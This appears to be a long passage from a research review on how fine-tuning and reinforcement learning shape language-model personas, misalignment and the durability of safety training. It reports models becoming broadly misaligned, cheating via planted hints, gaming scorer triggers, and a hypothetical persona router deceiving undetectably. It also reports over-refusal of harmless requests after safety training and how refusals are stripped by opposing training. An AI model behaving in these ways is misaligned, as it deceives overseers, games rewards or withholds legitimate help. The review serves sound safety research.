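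The same experiments suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning than in imitation. The team compared ordinary models with "helpful-only" versions, which OpenAI had not trained to refuse harmful requests. Both became misaligned to a similar degree with imitation, but the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned with reinforcement learning. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model gives, and a safety-trained model gives fewer bad ones to start with.

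The model's state before fine-tuning also helps predict where the damage appears. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment after narrow training is broad but uneven across questions. Before any narrow fine-tuning, they recorded the internal activity of pretrained and instruction-tuned models reading the test questions. From this activity alone, they could predict how well aligned the later answers to each question would be. We would expect this if the training was acting on structure that was already there, though this correlation cannot show that the structure caused the result.

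The persona selection model may not have predicted any of this. Most insecure code is written by careless programmers rather than malicious ones, so the theory would also have seemed to succeed if the fine-tuned model had merely become careless. The defence is that conditioning only requires malice to become more probable than before, which can happen alongside carelessness. The theory would have had more trouble explaining the opposite of another result that Marks and colleagues cite. A model trained to use archaic names for birds stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. Old bird names are evidence about when the speaker lived, and it is difficult to see what else would connect the two.

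### Asking for the bad behaviour

If emergent misalignment depends on what an answer implies about the speaker, developers should be able to prevent it by changing only the prompt, a technique called inoculation prompting. When the training prompt explicitly requests insecure code, the same flawed code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying.

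*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes models trained to write insecure code under a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) that called the assistant malicious and evil. This is the equal-likelihood case from the worked example, and the main prediction holds. The models showed no emergent misalignment with no system prompt, or with one asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. But the prediction that nothing changes is too strong, because the prompt "You are evil" brought out the misalignment fairly easily.

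A model told to be evil might behave badly without any special training, so bad behaviour under that instruction is by itself weak evidence of a lasting change. More surprisingly, the prompts "You write insecure code" and "You write secure code" also brought out some misalignment. Writing secure code is not a sign of bad character, so the models had apparently linked the bad behaviour partly to the subject of code and not only to a type of person. Conditioning on personas explains why the default behaviour stayed good, but not why the bad behaviour was linked to code.

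### Persona features and persona vectors

Behaviour alone cannot show whether a character existed before fine-tuning, so researchers have also looked inside the models. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks these down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations and found which of its 2.1 million features became more active after the model was trained on bad advice. They then steered the model by adding a feature's direction to its activations or subtracting it. The feature with the strongest effect, which they call the toxic persona feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and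 subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them.

The result with the original GPT-4o is good evidence for selection, since the researchers got malicious answers from a model that had never trained on the bad advice. But their search favored features formed in pretraining. They trained the autoencoder on pretraining text because they expected the important features to form there, so it would probably have missed a feature that existed only after fine-tuning. Marks and colleagues call a more general version of this worry a streetlight effect. If inherited features are easier to interpret than new ones, researchers will find mostly inherited features whatever the true proportions are.

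Persona vectors do a similar job for a single named trait. Researchers collect activations from responses that show the trait and from responses that do not, and subtract one average from the other:

$$v_{\text{trait}} = \mathrm{mean}(h \mid \text{trait present}) - \mathrm{mean}(h \mid \text{trait absent})$$

Here *h* is the activations. Adding a positive multiple of *v* strengthens the trait, and adding a negative multiple weakens it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that a plain-language description of the trait is enough to start the process, and that developers could use the vectors to monitor a model or correct unwanted shifts after fine-tuning.

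The research that Marks and colleagues cite found such vectors for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. The same vectors responded to instructions, examples in the prompt and training data. This supports the comparison between fine-tuning and conditioning. A prompt can only bring out what the model already has, so if training moves the model along the same vectors as a prompt does, it plausibly does something similar.

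### The Assistant Axis

The Assistant also seems to have roots in pretraining. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Each model answered 240 questions under five different instructions for each role. The researchers averaged the activations for each role and looked for the main ways the roles differed. In all three models, the largest difference ran from fantastical characters to roles such as evaluator and consultant, and the default Assistant was close to the evaluator and consultant end. They defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation for the default Assistant minus the average for the other roles.

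To see whether the axis predates post-training, the team extracted it from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the corresponding base models as they completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant led to completions with more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly comes from helpful human characters in the base model, and that post-training adds further associations, such as being an AI.

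Some of what the base models know about assistants may come from earlier assistants, since the web text they train on contains chatbot conversations. In that case, some of what they learned in pretraining would be copied from another model's post-training. The human characters that appeared under steering suggest that chatbot conversations are not the only source.

The axis measures how closely a model resembles its default persona, not how good its values are. Lu and colleagues found that models farther from the Assistant end were more likely to answer harmful requests, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But the "angel" and "demon" personas were about equally far from that end, and the demon gave more harmful answers.

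They also found that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant. The models stayed near it in long conversations about coding or writing, but drifted away in conversations that resembled therapy or pressed them about their own nature, even though no one was trying to make them misbehave. Other characters clearly remain available after post-training, as we would expect if the selection view is right.

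### What mathematics training does to conduct

This evidence makes selection among personas plausible, but it comes mostly from training models to imitate consistent examples, or from steering and prompting without training. No published experiment seems to have trained a model on random rewards and then measured its honesty, its refusals or any other value. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary RLVR with correct answers.

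In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) used five sets of harmful or sensitive requests to compare Qwen2.5 models before and after training. On average, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics or code lowered the share of harmful responses by 3.2 percentage points, while training on worked reasoning to imitate raised it by 24.8 points. They conclude that RLVR maintains safety, but the results for the mathematics-trained models are less uniform on the largest test, which has 1,000 requests.

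| Starting model | Training on mathematics | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR with GRPO | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR with REINFORCE++, a related algorithm | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR with GRPO | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR with GRPO | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR with GRPO | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
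| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

The average improvement comes largely from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with little safety training to lose. The two Instruct models, which Alibaba had already trained as assistants, became somewhat more harmful. The larger one's rise of nearly six points is well outside the margin of error, though much smaller than the rise after imitation. Even the base model's improvement is uncertain, because its score on a second harmfulness measure, which runs from 0 to 4, barely changed (from 2.90 to 2.76 in the run with the largest drop).

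So mathematics training has a modest effect on conduct, which can go in either direction. Cho and colleagues also offer a proof that safety should not change if safe and unsafe responses are equally likely to earn the reward. The proof assumes the ideal solution to the training objective, under which the change in safety on a given prompt depends on the covariance between how safe each kind of response is and how strongly the reward favours it.

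That result is valid, but it assumes that training on one prompt doesn't affect the responses to others. A request for help with a crime has no mathematics reward, so the ideal solution leaves the model's response to it unchanged by definition. In a real network, the same parameters produce the responses to mathematics problems and to such requests, so training on one could change the other.

Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, apply similar reasoning to style. They treat a response as a style plus a line of reasoning, and show that training on a problem reweights the styles according to how often each leads to the right answer:

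$$\pi_{\text{new}}(s) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(s)\,\big[1 + (e^{1/\beta} - 1)\,\mu(s)\big]$$

Here *μ*(*s*) is the chance of a correct answer in style *s*, and a smaller *β* means stronger training. Even the strongest training cannot favour one style over another by more than the ratio of their success rates. If a patient teacher solves a problem 60% of the time and a sullen teenager 20%, the teacher gains by a factor of at most three. If the two are equally good at mathematics, the reward does not distinguish between them. This limit again applies to one problem at a time, and small effects could add up over many.

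In their experiment, they trained copies of one model on school-level word problems and then tested how consistently each stayed in character during role-play. The score fell only slightly after RLVR, from 3.19 to 3.06, but fell to 2.53 after training to imitate correct solutions. When they added a randomly chosen persona to each training prompt and kept the mathematics reward, the score rose to 3.41. The same reward therefore changed the model's role-play in opposite directions, depending on the prompts. Staying in character is a skill, not a value, so this is only indirect evidence about the premise.

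Correct-answer rewards have a predictable effect on one trait close to honesty, the willingness to admit not knowing. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists reduced abstention among the side effects of this training, along with poorly calibrated confidence and less faithful instruction-following. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess sometimes earns a reward but "I don't know" never does, so the model learns to guess. Mathematics training thus changes the model's conduct, but the change comes from information in the reward that a random reward would lack.

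### Where the comparison breaks down

In mathematics, good reasoning habits lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. That is why rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own majority answers worked almost as well as rewarding correct ones. With values, the most common answer only shows which attitude is most common in the model. If a base model usually flatters people, rewarding its majority answers will make it flatter them more consistently.

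By the same reasoning, random rewards may not undo safety training. If clipping explains the gains, random rewards strengthen whatever a model already tends to do. A safety-trained assistant already tends to refuse harmful requests, so random rewards might at first make it refuse them more often. This is a conjecture, and random rewards also caused many OLMo-2 runs to collapse, which could damage refusals along with everything else.

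A value such as honesty also differs from a habit of reasoning such as writing Python to solve a problem. The habit is visible and belongs to one kind of task, while honesty has to hold across many kinds of situation, including those where a lie would be useful. A few words can change a habit. In an experiment on competition problems, opening with "Alright" accounted for about a third of the gain, and it would be rash to call that kind of change a change in values.

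Even emergent misalignment may partly be a change in style. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI link six of the ten features that most strongly controlled it in GPT-4o to sarcasm or satire, directly or loosely, and the toxic persona feature made the model sound like a comically evil character. A model that has learned the style of comically bad advice is still unsafe to deploy. But it may differ from a model that would pursue harmful goals over a long task, and testing with 44 short prompts is a poor way to tell them apart.

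The mathematics results are also less general than the persona results. Random rewards gave large gains on Qwen2.5-Math but mostly failed on Llama and OLMo, and OLMo-2 began to respond to them only around the time its mid-training introduced arithmetic problems. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved little when Chen and colleagues trained it on harder problems. If the effect does not carry over reliably from one set of mathematics problems to another, we should not expect it to extend to honesty. By contrast, the main dimension of persona space was nearly the same in Gemma, Qwen and Llama. The case for selection among personas therefore does not depend on the mathematics results and gains little from them.

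The few-prompt result seems more likely to carry over to character and values than the random-reward result. Singling out a persona with a probability of 2% takes only about 5.6 bits, and a reward that consistently favoured bad answers to a single question could supply that many. It is unclear whether the model would then take on that persona in general or just learn to answer that one question badly. A general trait is the simplest explanation of thousands of varied examples, but a single prompt leaves many narrower explanations open. Training on one algebra problem did generalise to other mathematics, but much of that gain came from correcting a fault in how the model finished its answers. A fairly small experiment could settle this by rewarding a trait on one prompt and testing for it on others.

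### Is there anything besides the persona?

Even if personas carry over from pretraining, alignment fine-tuning would do more than select among them if it also created something outside them. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and they describe a range of views about where an assistant's goals come from.

On the operating system view, the network is a neutral simulator, and only the characters it simulates have goals. On the opposite view, the network is a shoggoth, an alien creature from horror fiction that wears the Assistant as a mask. It has its own goals and could in principle drop the mask. On the router view, which lies between these two, post-training builds a simple mechanism that selects which persona speaks, and that mechanism can serve a goal that none of the personas has.

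A router that selects which character a model plays could deceive users even if none of the characters is deceitful. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a lying Alice, or it could learn to switch to Bob when asked about the Games. If it switches, Bob is telling the truth when he says he doesn't know, so someone who examined each character for dishonesty would find none.

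Marks and colleagues report an experiment that does not fit easily with the strictest selection view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to decide between a task the model prefers and one it strongly disprefers, and had the model predict the result. In one example, it continued with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. The base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Prediction alone gives no reason to favour the result the Assistant prefers, so post-training had also changed how the model continues text outside the Assistant's turns.

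That result does not decide between the views. The network may have acquired preferences of its own, as the shoggoth view suggests, or the Assistant's traits may have leaked into everything the network writes. Studies of internal features are also inconclusive. Some features appear only after post-training, and these often relate to refusals or to questions about the model's emotions. In one study they made up less than 1% of the total, but a small number of features could still matter a lot. Researchers may also have missed others by looking where features are easiest to find.

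Marks and colleagues think much larger post-training may weaken the case for elicitation and leave models less like their base models. They did not find that their account became any worse at predicting assistants' behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, and they think it could either stay as useful or become much less so.

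## How durable safety training would be if it only selects

Except in a special case, the amount of training needed to remove a behaviour differs noticeably from the amount needed to add it. Many people conclude from the selection view that safety training is easily undone, but that conclusion depends on the two amounts being about equal.

### What a cheap gain implies about the cost of losing it

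In the idealised odds formula, a reward multiplies the odds of the rewarded behaviour, and the opposite reward divides them. Suppose one base model refuses 10% of harmful requests, another refuses 60%, and safety training raises both to 99%. The first model's odds of refusing rise from 1/9 to 99, a factor of 891. The second model's odds rise from 1.5 to 99, a factor of 66. To bring either model down to refusing half the time, later training has to divide its odds by 99.

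The model that started at 60% took much less training to make safe, but it is no easier to make unsafe. A gain that takes little training only means that the trained model is still close to its starting point, so returning it to that point would also take little training. The harm this would do depends on what the base model favoured. The model that started at 60% would go back to refusing most harmful requests, while the other would go back to answering most of them.

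Real base models seem more like the one that starts at 10%. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful requests to the base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma. GPT-4 rated 69% of Llama's responses and 85% of Gemma's as harmful, compared with 0% and 2% for the assistants built from them. These base models' preference for harmful responses gives good reason to worry about refusals, which the selection view alone would not.

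### Three ways to lose a safe behaviour

Durability also depends on what happens to the model after safety training. A developer may train it further on harmless material, such as summaries or database queries, or someone may train it to do the opposite of what safety training taught it. Its behaviour may also drift during a long conversation, even though its parameters don't change.

If safety training only selects a character, the model can drift to another during a long conversation, because the conversation acts as a prompt and a prompt can bring out any character the model can still play. If the Assistant starts out 99 times as likely as some other character, and each message makes the other character 1.5 times as likely relative to the Assistant, the other character is more likely after 12 messages. This would explain why drift along the Assistant Axis depended on the topic of conversation,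 since long conversations about coding presumably contain little evidence for a different character. Each new conversation starts from the default again, so drift does no lasting damage to the model.

Several teams, including Qi and colleagues, report that very small amounts of opposing training can remove a model's refusals. The selection view predicts this, but the finding isn't strong evidence for the view, because refusals that a model had learned from scratch might be just as easy to remove.

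The effect of fine-tuning on harmless data is the hardest to predict, because it can change refusals only indirectly, through the parameters that refusals share with the responses being trained.

### Suppressed or removed

Safety training can make a behaviour rare without making it impossible. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one in every 1,000 harmful requests. A test with 330 such requests would miss the behaviour about 72% of the time, and a test with 1,000 would miss it about 37% of the time. But an assistant that received ten million such requests would produce about 10,000 harmful answers.

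Later training can also sample the behaviour and reinforce it. If a faulty reward favoured the one harmful answer in a group of eight, that answer would get an advantage of +2.65. But if the model produced the behaviour only once in a billion responses, a run that sampled a million responses would have only a 0.1% chance of encountering it, so the behaviour would be effectively removed for a run of that size.

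The distinction between suppression and removal, like that between selection and creation, therefore depends on the number of samples. It also depends on the type of training. Reinforcement learning is slow to amplify a rare behaviour because the model must first produce it, whereas imitation uses training data that already contain it. In the simple case with two options, imitation raises the log-odds of a behaviour with probability *p* at a rate proportional to 1 − *p* instead of *p*(1 − *p*). When *p* is 0.001, imitation is a thousand times faster at first. Making a behaviour rare is thus much better protection against accidental rewards than against examples of the behaviour in later training data.

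### Safety in the first few words

Qi and colleagues argue that much safety training is fragile because it mainly changes how responses begin. The Llama 2 assistant began 96% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they made the base models begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" and continue on their own, the share of harmful responses fell from 69% to 2% for Llama and from 85% to 1% for Gemma.

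This is some of the most direct evidence that safety training selects. The base models could already complete a refusal and just rarely started one. It also shows how safety training can succeed while changing very little. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

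Here *x* is the request and *h* is the harmful answer. Training can bring the product close to zero by lowering only the first factor. The team compared how the assistants and their base models predicted each token of a harmful answer, and found most of the difference in the first few tokens.

Once a response has begun badly, the assistant continues it much as the base model would. Marks and colleagues explain this in terms of character, arguing that if the Assistant's reply opens by complying, the most plausible continuation is that the Assistant complies. Ordinary training does little to correct this. People who write example refusals do not begin them with half a harmful answer. A model that nearly always opens with a refusal also rarely produces a harmful continuation that training could penalise.

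Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned both assistants on ordinary, harmless tasks and measured how often each gave harmful answers afterwards. In a second version, they penalised changes to the model's predictions, most heavily for the first five tokens.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 2, first tokens protected | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | – | 1.8% |
| Summarising conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
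| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| School-level mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% |

Protecting the first tokens of Llama's responses prevented most of the damage, so much of the loss came from changes to how its responses began. But Gemma's refusals were just as formulaic (97% began with "I am unable"), and harmless training hardly affected them. Knowing that a model's safety training is shallow is therefore not enough to predict how harmless training will affect it.

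Safety training also doesn't have to be shallow. Qi and colleagues retrained the Llama assistant on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. When a response began with 40 tokens of harmful text, the original assistant continued harmfully 57% of the time, and the retrained one 4.5%. The retrained assistant also lost less of its safety when trained further on harmless data, though opposing training could still remove that safety.

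A later paper, *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), compares training in stages with standard DPO, which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Across three models, training in stages suppressed unsafe text about three times as much in total as DPO did. Between tokens 20 and 100, where shallow training has usually lost its effect, average suppression was 9.0 on the paper's scale, compared with 3.3 for DPO.

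*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examines the model's internal activity when the markers that normally open the assistant's turn are inserted partway through a response. The activity at those markers distinguished harmful from harmless text, and did so more clearly the longer the response had run. A model can apparently represent that it is writing something harmful and keep writing it. Deeper safety training can therefore connect an existing representation to a refusal.

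### Returning towards pretraining

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is more pessimistic. It argues that language models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to pull them back towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining. Its theory treats a model as a compressor of all its training data. As the model trains on new data, its fit to each older data set worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that data set's size. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times larger than the safety data, the fit to the safety data worsens roughly 10,000 times faster than the fit to the pretraining data.

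One experiment tested whether it is easier to move a model back to an earlier stage of fine-tuning than forward to a later one. The team saved copies of a model at successive points in its fine-tuning and trained each copy on text written by the others. Training a later copy on an earlier copy's text always gave a lower loss than training the earlier copy on the later one's text, but the gap was sometimes tiny (0.2320 against 0.2327 in one case). The lower loss may also just mean that the earlier copy wrote more predictable text.

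In another experiment, which is harder to explain away, Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews and then on negative ones. Models given more positive reviews scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The same happened with safe and unsafe conversations. The scores then levelled off, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the models nearly reaching their pretrained behaviour. Across models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the fall was steeper in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

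This is worse than the odds formula predicts, because more safety training should leave larger odds for later training to overcome. Part of the reason may be that imitation makes its largest updates on examples to which the model gives the lowest probability, so the first updates to a heavily trained model are bigger. That would explain the faster fall but not the lower end point.

The theory should apply to any new data that differ from the old, but this experiment used only opposing data. Gemma's results suggest that harmless data do not always have the same effect. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adds that the training examples that trigger the return most strongly are those whose target text differs most from what the safety-trained model would predict. If this is right, developers could keep more of a model's safety by choosing their harmless data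 carefully.

### Suppression that lasted

Elasticity can also favour good behaviour. If a model behaved well at first and picked up a bad habit later, a pull back towards its earlier training should help. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied such models in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. They trained models to misbehave, suppressed the behaviour with different methods, and then trained the models again to see whether it returned.

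One model learned to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer. Another was trained on insecure code and became broadly misaligned. The suppression methods included imitation of good responses, GRPO, and unlearning, which trains a model to make its bad responses less likely. The team also introduced PEARL, a variant of GRPO that cuts off the misbehaving model's earlier bad responses at random points, has the model continue from there, and rewards continuations that recover.

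PEARL addresses a weakness of on-policy training. Once a model behaves well most of the time, it almost never samples a half-finished bad response, so training rarely teaches it to recover from one.

Immediately after suppression, most methods appeared to reduce cheating. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B followed the misleading hint on 26% of the questions it could otherwise answer before it was taught to cheat, and on 70% afterwards. Imitation reduced this to 5.9%, GRPO to 6.6% and PEARL to 2.0%. Unlearning only reduced it to 45%. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, unlearning reduced cheating to 0.6%, but only because the model could hardly answer questions with hints (it got 0.7% right).

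Harmless training on 6,000 worked reasoning examples then raised GPT-OSS-20B's cheating rate to 11.1% in the version trained by imitation, 12.4% in the GRPO version and 4.1% in the PEARL version, all still well below the original model's 26%. In Qwen3-4B, GRPO had failed to suppress cheating, and the same harmless training cut the rate from 75% to 5%. In the insecure-code model, harmless training also reduced the misalignment left after imitation from 3.6% to 0.9%. So harmless training can weaken the suppression of a habit or largely remove the habit, depending on the model and what it has learned before.

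The opposing training tests whether suppression had removed the misalignment or only hidden it. If it was only hidden, it should return faster than it appears in a model that never had it. The table shows the share of misaligned answers from GPT-OSS-20B after training on different amounts of insecure code.

| Starting model | No insecure code | 2,000 examples | 6,000 | 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
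| Original, never misaligned | 1.5% | 13.3% | 19.1% | 26.5% |
| Suppressed by imitation | 3.8% | 7.2% | 10.5% | 14.8% |
| Suppressed by imitation, then GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Suppressed by imitation, then PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.7% |

All three suppressed models became misaligned more slowly than the original, so opposing training did not easily bring back the behaviour the developer had suppressed. However, the suppression training may have added resistance without removing the old behaviour.

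Part of PEARL's advantage comes from sampling more responses per prompt. In a comparison without the imitation stage, the share of misaligned answers after 18,000 examples was 3.2% for GRPO with eight responses per prompt, 1.5% for GRPO with 24, and 0.1% for PEARL with 24. PEARL also trained on scores from the judge that measured the results, but its lead held when He and colleagues used other judges.

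The cheating model was less resistant. After 2,000 more examples of cheating, its cheating rate rose to about 36% with either imitation or GRPO, and to 22% with PEARL. In Qwen3-4B, imitation held up better than PEARL under the same amount of opposing training. He and colleagues think imitation did well in that model because its examples could target the hints directly.

The main limit on these results is that both bad habits came from brief fine-tuning of models that already behaved fairly well. A harmful tendency that a base model learned over trillions of tokens may be harder to suppress permanently. On Ji and colleagues' account, the model's tendency to revert to its pretrained behavior would then work against the developer.

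### Training that changes less

How much harmless training disturbs a model may also depend on whether the training is on-policy. Suppose a model answers a type of question correctly and briefly 30% of the time, correctly and at length 10% of the time, and wrongly 60% of the time. Under the odds formula, on-policy training that raises accuracy to 80% gives 60% brief correct answers and 20% long ones, so brief correct answers remain three times as common as long ones. Training the model to imitate a writer who always answers at length could reach the same accuracy with 80% long correct answers and no brief ones. The second change is about four times as large, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

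The formula gives the way of reaching 80% accuracy that stays closest to the original model. Researchers have called on-policy training's tendency to stay close to the original model "RL's razor". The formula is an idealisation, and staying close on mathematics questions does not guarantee that answers to other questions stay the same. But the formula fits Cho and colleagues' finding that training models to imitate worked reasoning damaged safety much more than reinforcement learning did.

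### When every sampled response is unsafe

On-policy training has a weakness of its own when the aim is to teach safety. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, point out that GRPO learns about safety only from groups that contain both safe and unsafe responses. If a model responds safely to a request with probability *p*, the chance of such a group is

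$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

where *G* is the group size. With eight responses, the chance is 99% when *p* is one half but only 8% when *p* is 1%. Without a mixed group, training cannot tell the worst case, eight unsafe responses, from the best. When the team trained reasoning models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families on harmful requests, about half of the groups were entirely unsafe.

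On the hardest requests, the unsafe responses persisted and became more varied. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the entropy bonus that many versions of GRPO include. When the rewards cancel out, only the bonus and the penalty for moving away from the reference model remain. If the two have equal weight and the model can reach only unsafe responses, the optimal solution replaces each response's probability with its square root, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Two unsafe responses with probabilities of 80% and 20% would move to 67% and 33%. The extra variety may have helped Wang and colleagues' model keep improving on mathematics after it had mastered its one problem, but here it only makes the unsafe responses more diverse.

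The formula also implies a limit on how far training can suppress a behaviour. If a model is unsafe once in a thousand responses, fewer than 1% of groups of eight responses contain an unsafe one, so training has very little signal for lowering the rate further. Reinforcement learning can therefore suppress a behaviour without removing it, because the behaviour becomes too rare to correct.

The team's remedy adds written examples of safe answers for the model to imitate. On Qwen3-8B, plain GRPO reduced the average error across four safety tests from 19.6% to 15.5%, and the full method reduced it to 1.9%. One of the tests counts refusals of harmless requests as errors. Three other fixes for groups with identical rewards did no better than plain GRPO. ThinkSafe, which supplied the safe answers, reached 4.5% on its own, so most of the improvement probably came from imitation.

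Training can avoid this stall when what a model learns from easier requests carries over to harder ones. On an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, plain GRPO cut the average error from 39% to 16%, although the model also began refusing about a quarter of harmless requests. Still, reinforcement can select a safe response only if the model produces one at least occasionally. If it never does, developers have to supply one.

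### Changing what there is to select

If post-training mostly selects from what pretraining provides, developers could make safety more durable by changing the pretraining data. A model that reverted towards its pretrained behaviour would then revert to better behaviour. Marks and colleagues cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that the finished assistant behaved worse when descriptions of bad AI behaviour were given more weight in the pretraining data, and better when descriptions of good behaviour were.

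These effects lasted through post-training, which is a test of durability. Worryingly, post-training also failed to erase the influence of the bad examples. These results do not establish whether good examples would protect a model against opposing training.

Marks and colleagues suggest writing stories about AIs that behave admirably and adding them to pretraining or mid-training. They think this matters most for traits that few fictional characters have, such as comfort with being switched off. Existing stories include AI characters like HAL 9000, and assistants early in post-training sometimes express a wish to take over the world to make paperclips, a standard example from writing about dangerous AI.

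### Which claims about durability follow

The selection view implies that alternatives to the Assistant survive safety training, so we should expect that some conversations can bring them out and that opposing training can build on them. Opposing training may still not succeed quickly, as the models that He and colleagues trained with PEARL show.

It also does not imply that training on harmless data will erode safety. The same harmless data made Llama 2 much less safe and left Gemma almost unchanged, although safety training had given both the same kind of formulaic refusals. To predict a model's outcome, we would need to know what its earlier training favours and which of its parameters the new training will change.

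If models do tend to return towards pretraining, a safety value that training selected may last longer than one that training created, because pretraining would give at least some support to the selected value and none to the created one. On this point, the selection view gives more reason for optimism than the view that training creates values.

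## How weak or faulty rewards shift values without intent

Developers can also change a model's behaviour by accident, when a reward favours something they did not intend. The effect depends on the kind of fault. Random noise favours no particular behaviour. A systematic error repeatedly rewards the same wrong behaviour. A reward based on the model's own majority answer favours whatever the model already says most often. Noise is much less likely than the other two faults to shift a model's values, although the mathematics results may suggest that any weak reward can do so.

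### Noise that favours nothing

A scorer can reward a bad response (a false positive) or withhold the reward from a good one (a false negative). Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of such mistakes. If the mistakes are random, meaning that they depend only on whether the response was good, they shrink the average difference in reward between good and bad responses from 1 to

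$$J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}$$

where *ρ*⁺ is the share of bad responses that earn a reward and *ρ*⁻ is the share of good responses that do not. When *J* is positive, the model should still learn the intended behaviour, only more slowly. When *J* is zero its behaviour should drift, and when *J* is negative it should learn the opposite. A coin toss gives a *J* of zero, so the random-reward experiments are an extreme case, and the noise in an ordinary reward is usually much milder.

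Some models learn well despite noisy rewards. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, although *J* was still positive, so the formula misses some factor that matters.

In safety training, the main risk from noisy rewards is that they change the model too little. Suppose a model refuses 10% of harmful requests, and training with accurate rewards would multiply its odds of refusing by 1,000, raising its refusal rate to 99%. If the scorer is wrong about 20% of good responses and 20% of bad ones, *J* is 0.6. Under the idealised odds formula, the same training then multiplies the odds by 1,000^0.6, or about 63, and the model refuses only 88% of harmful requests. The noise weakens the shift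 towards refusal without reversing it, which leaves the model closer to its harmful starting point.

### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

A systematic error in the reward depends on some feature of the response, so a model can learn to produce that feature. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models to add and subtract decimal numbers, and built faults into the scorer. One scorer rewarded any response that contained the word "Certainly", whether or not the answer was correct. According to Gupta and Joshi's figures, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate scorer. When the rewarded word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%.

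When rewarded for saying "Certainly", the models added a cheerful opening and then mostly reasoned as before, but when rewarded for "python", they began writing code and inventing its output. Shao and colleagues had also rewarded "python" in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and that model's score rose. Code went with correct answers in Qwen2.5-Math but with wrong ones in these models, so the effect of the reward depended on what else the model tended to do when it used the word.

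Egashira and colleagues measure this with what they call the conditional advantage of a trigger *t*:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y \in S_t} A^{*}(y)$$

Here *S_t* is the set of sampled responses that contain the trigger, and *A*\* is the advantage an accurate scorer would give each one. Tests of many three-token phrases as triggers showed a fairly consistent pattern.

| Trigger before training | Appears in better answers | Appears in worse answers |
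|---|---|---|
| Common | Accuracy levels off too low | Accuracy collapses |
| Rare | Trigger spreads, accuracy levels off | Trigger dies out, little effect |

"Rare" is relative here, because the team chose phrases that appeared in between 5% and 15% of responses.

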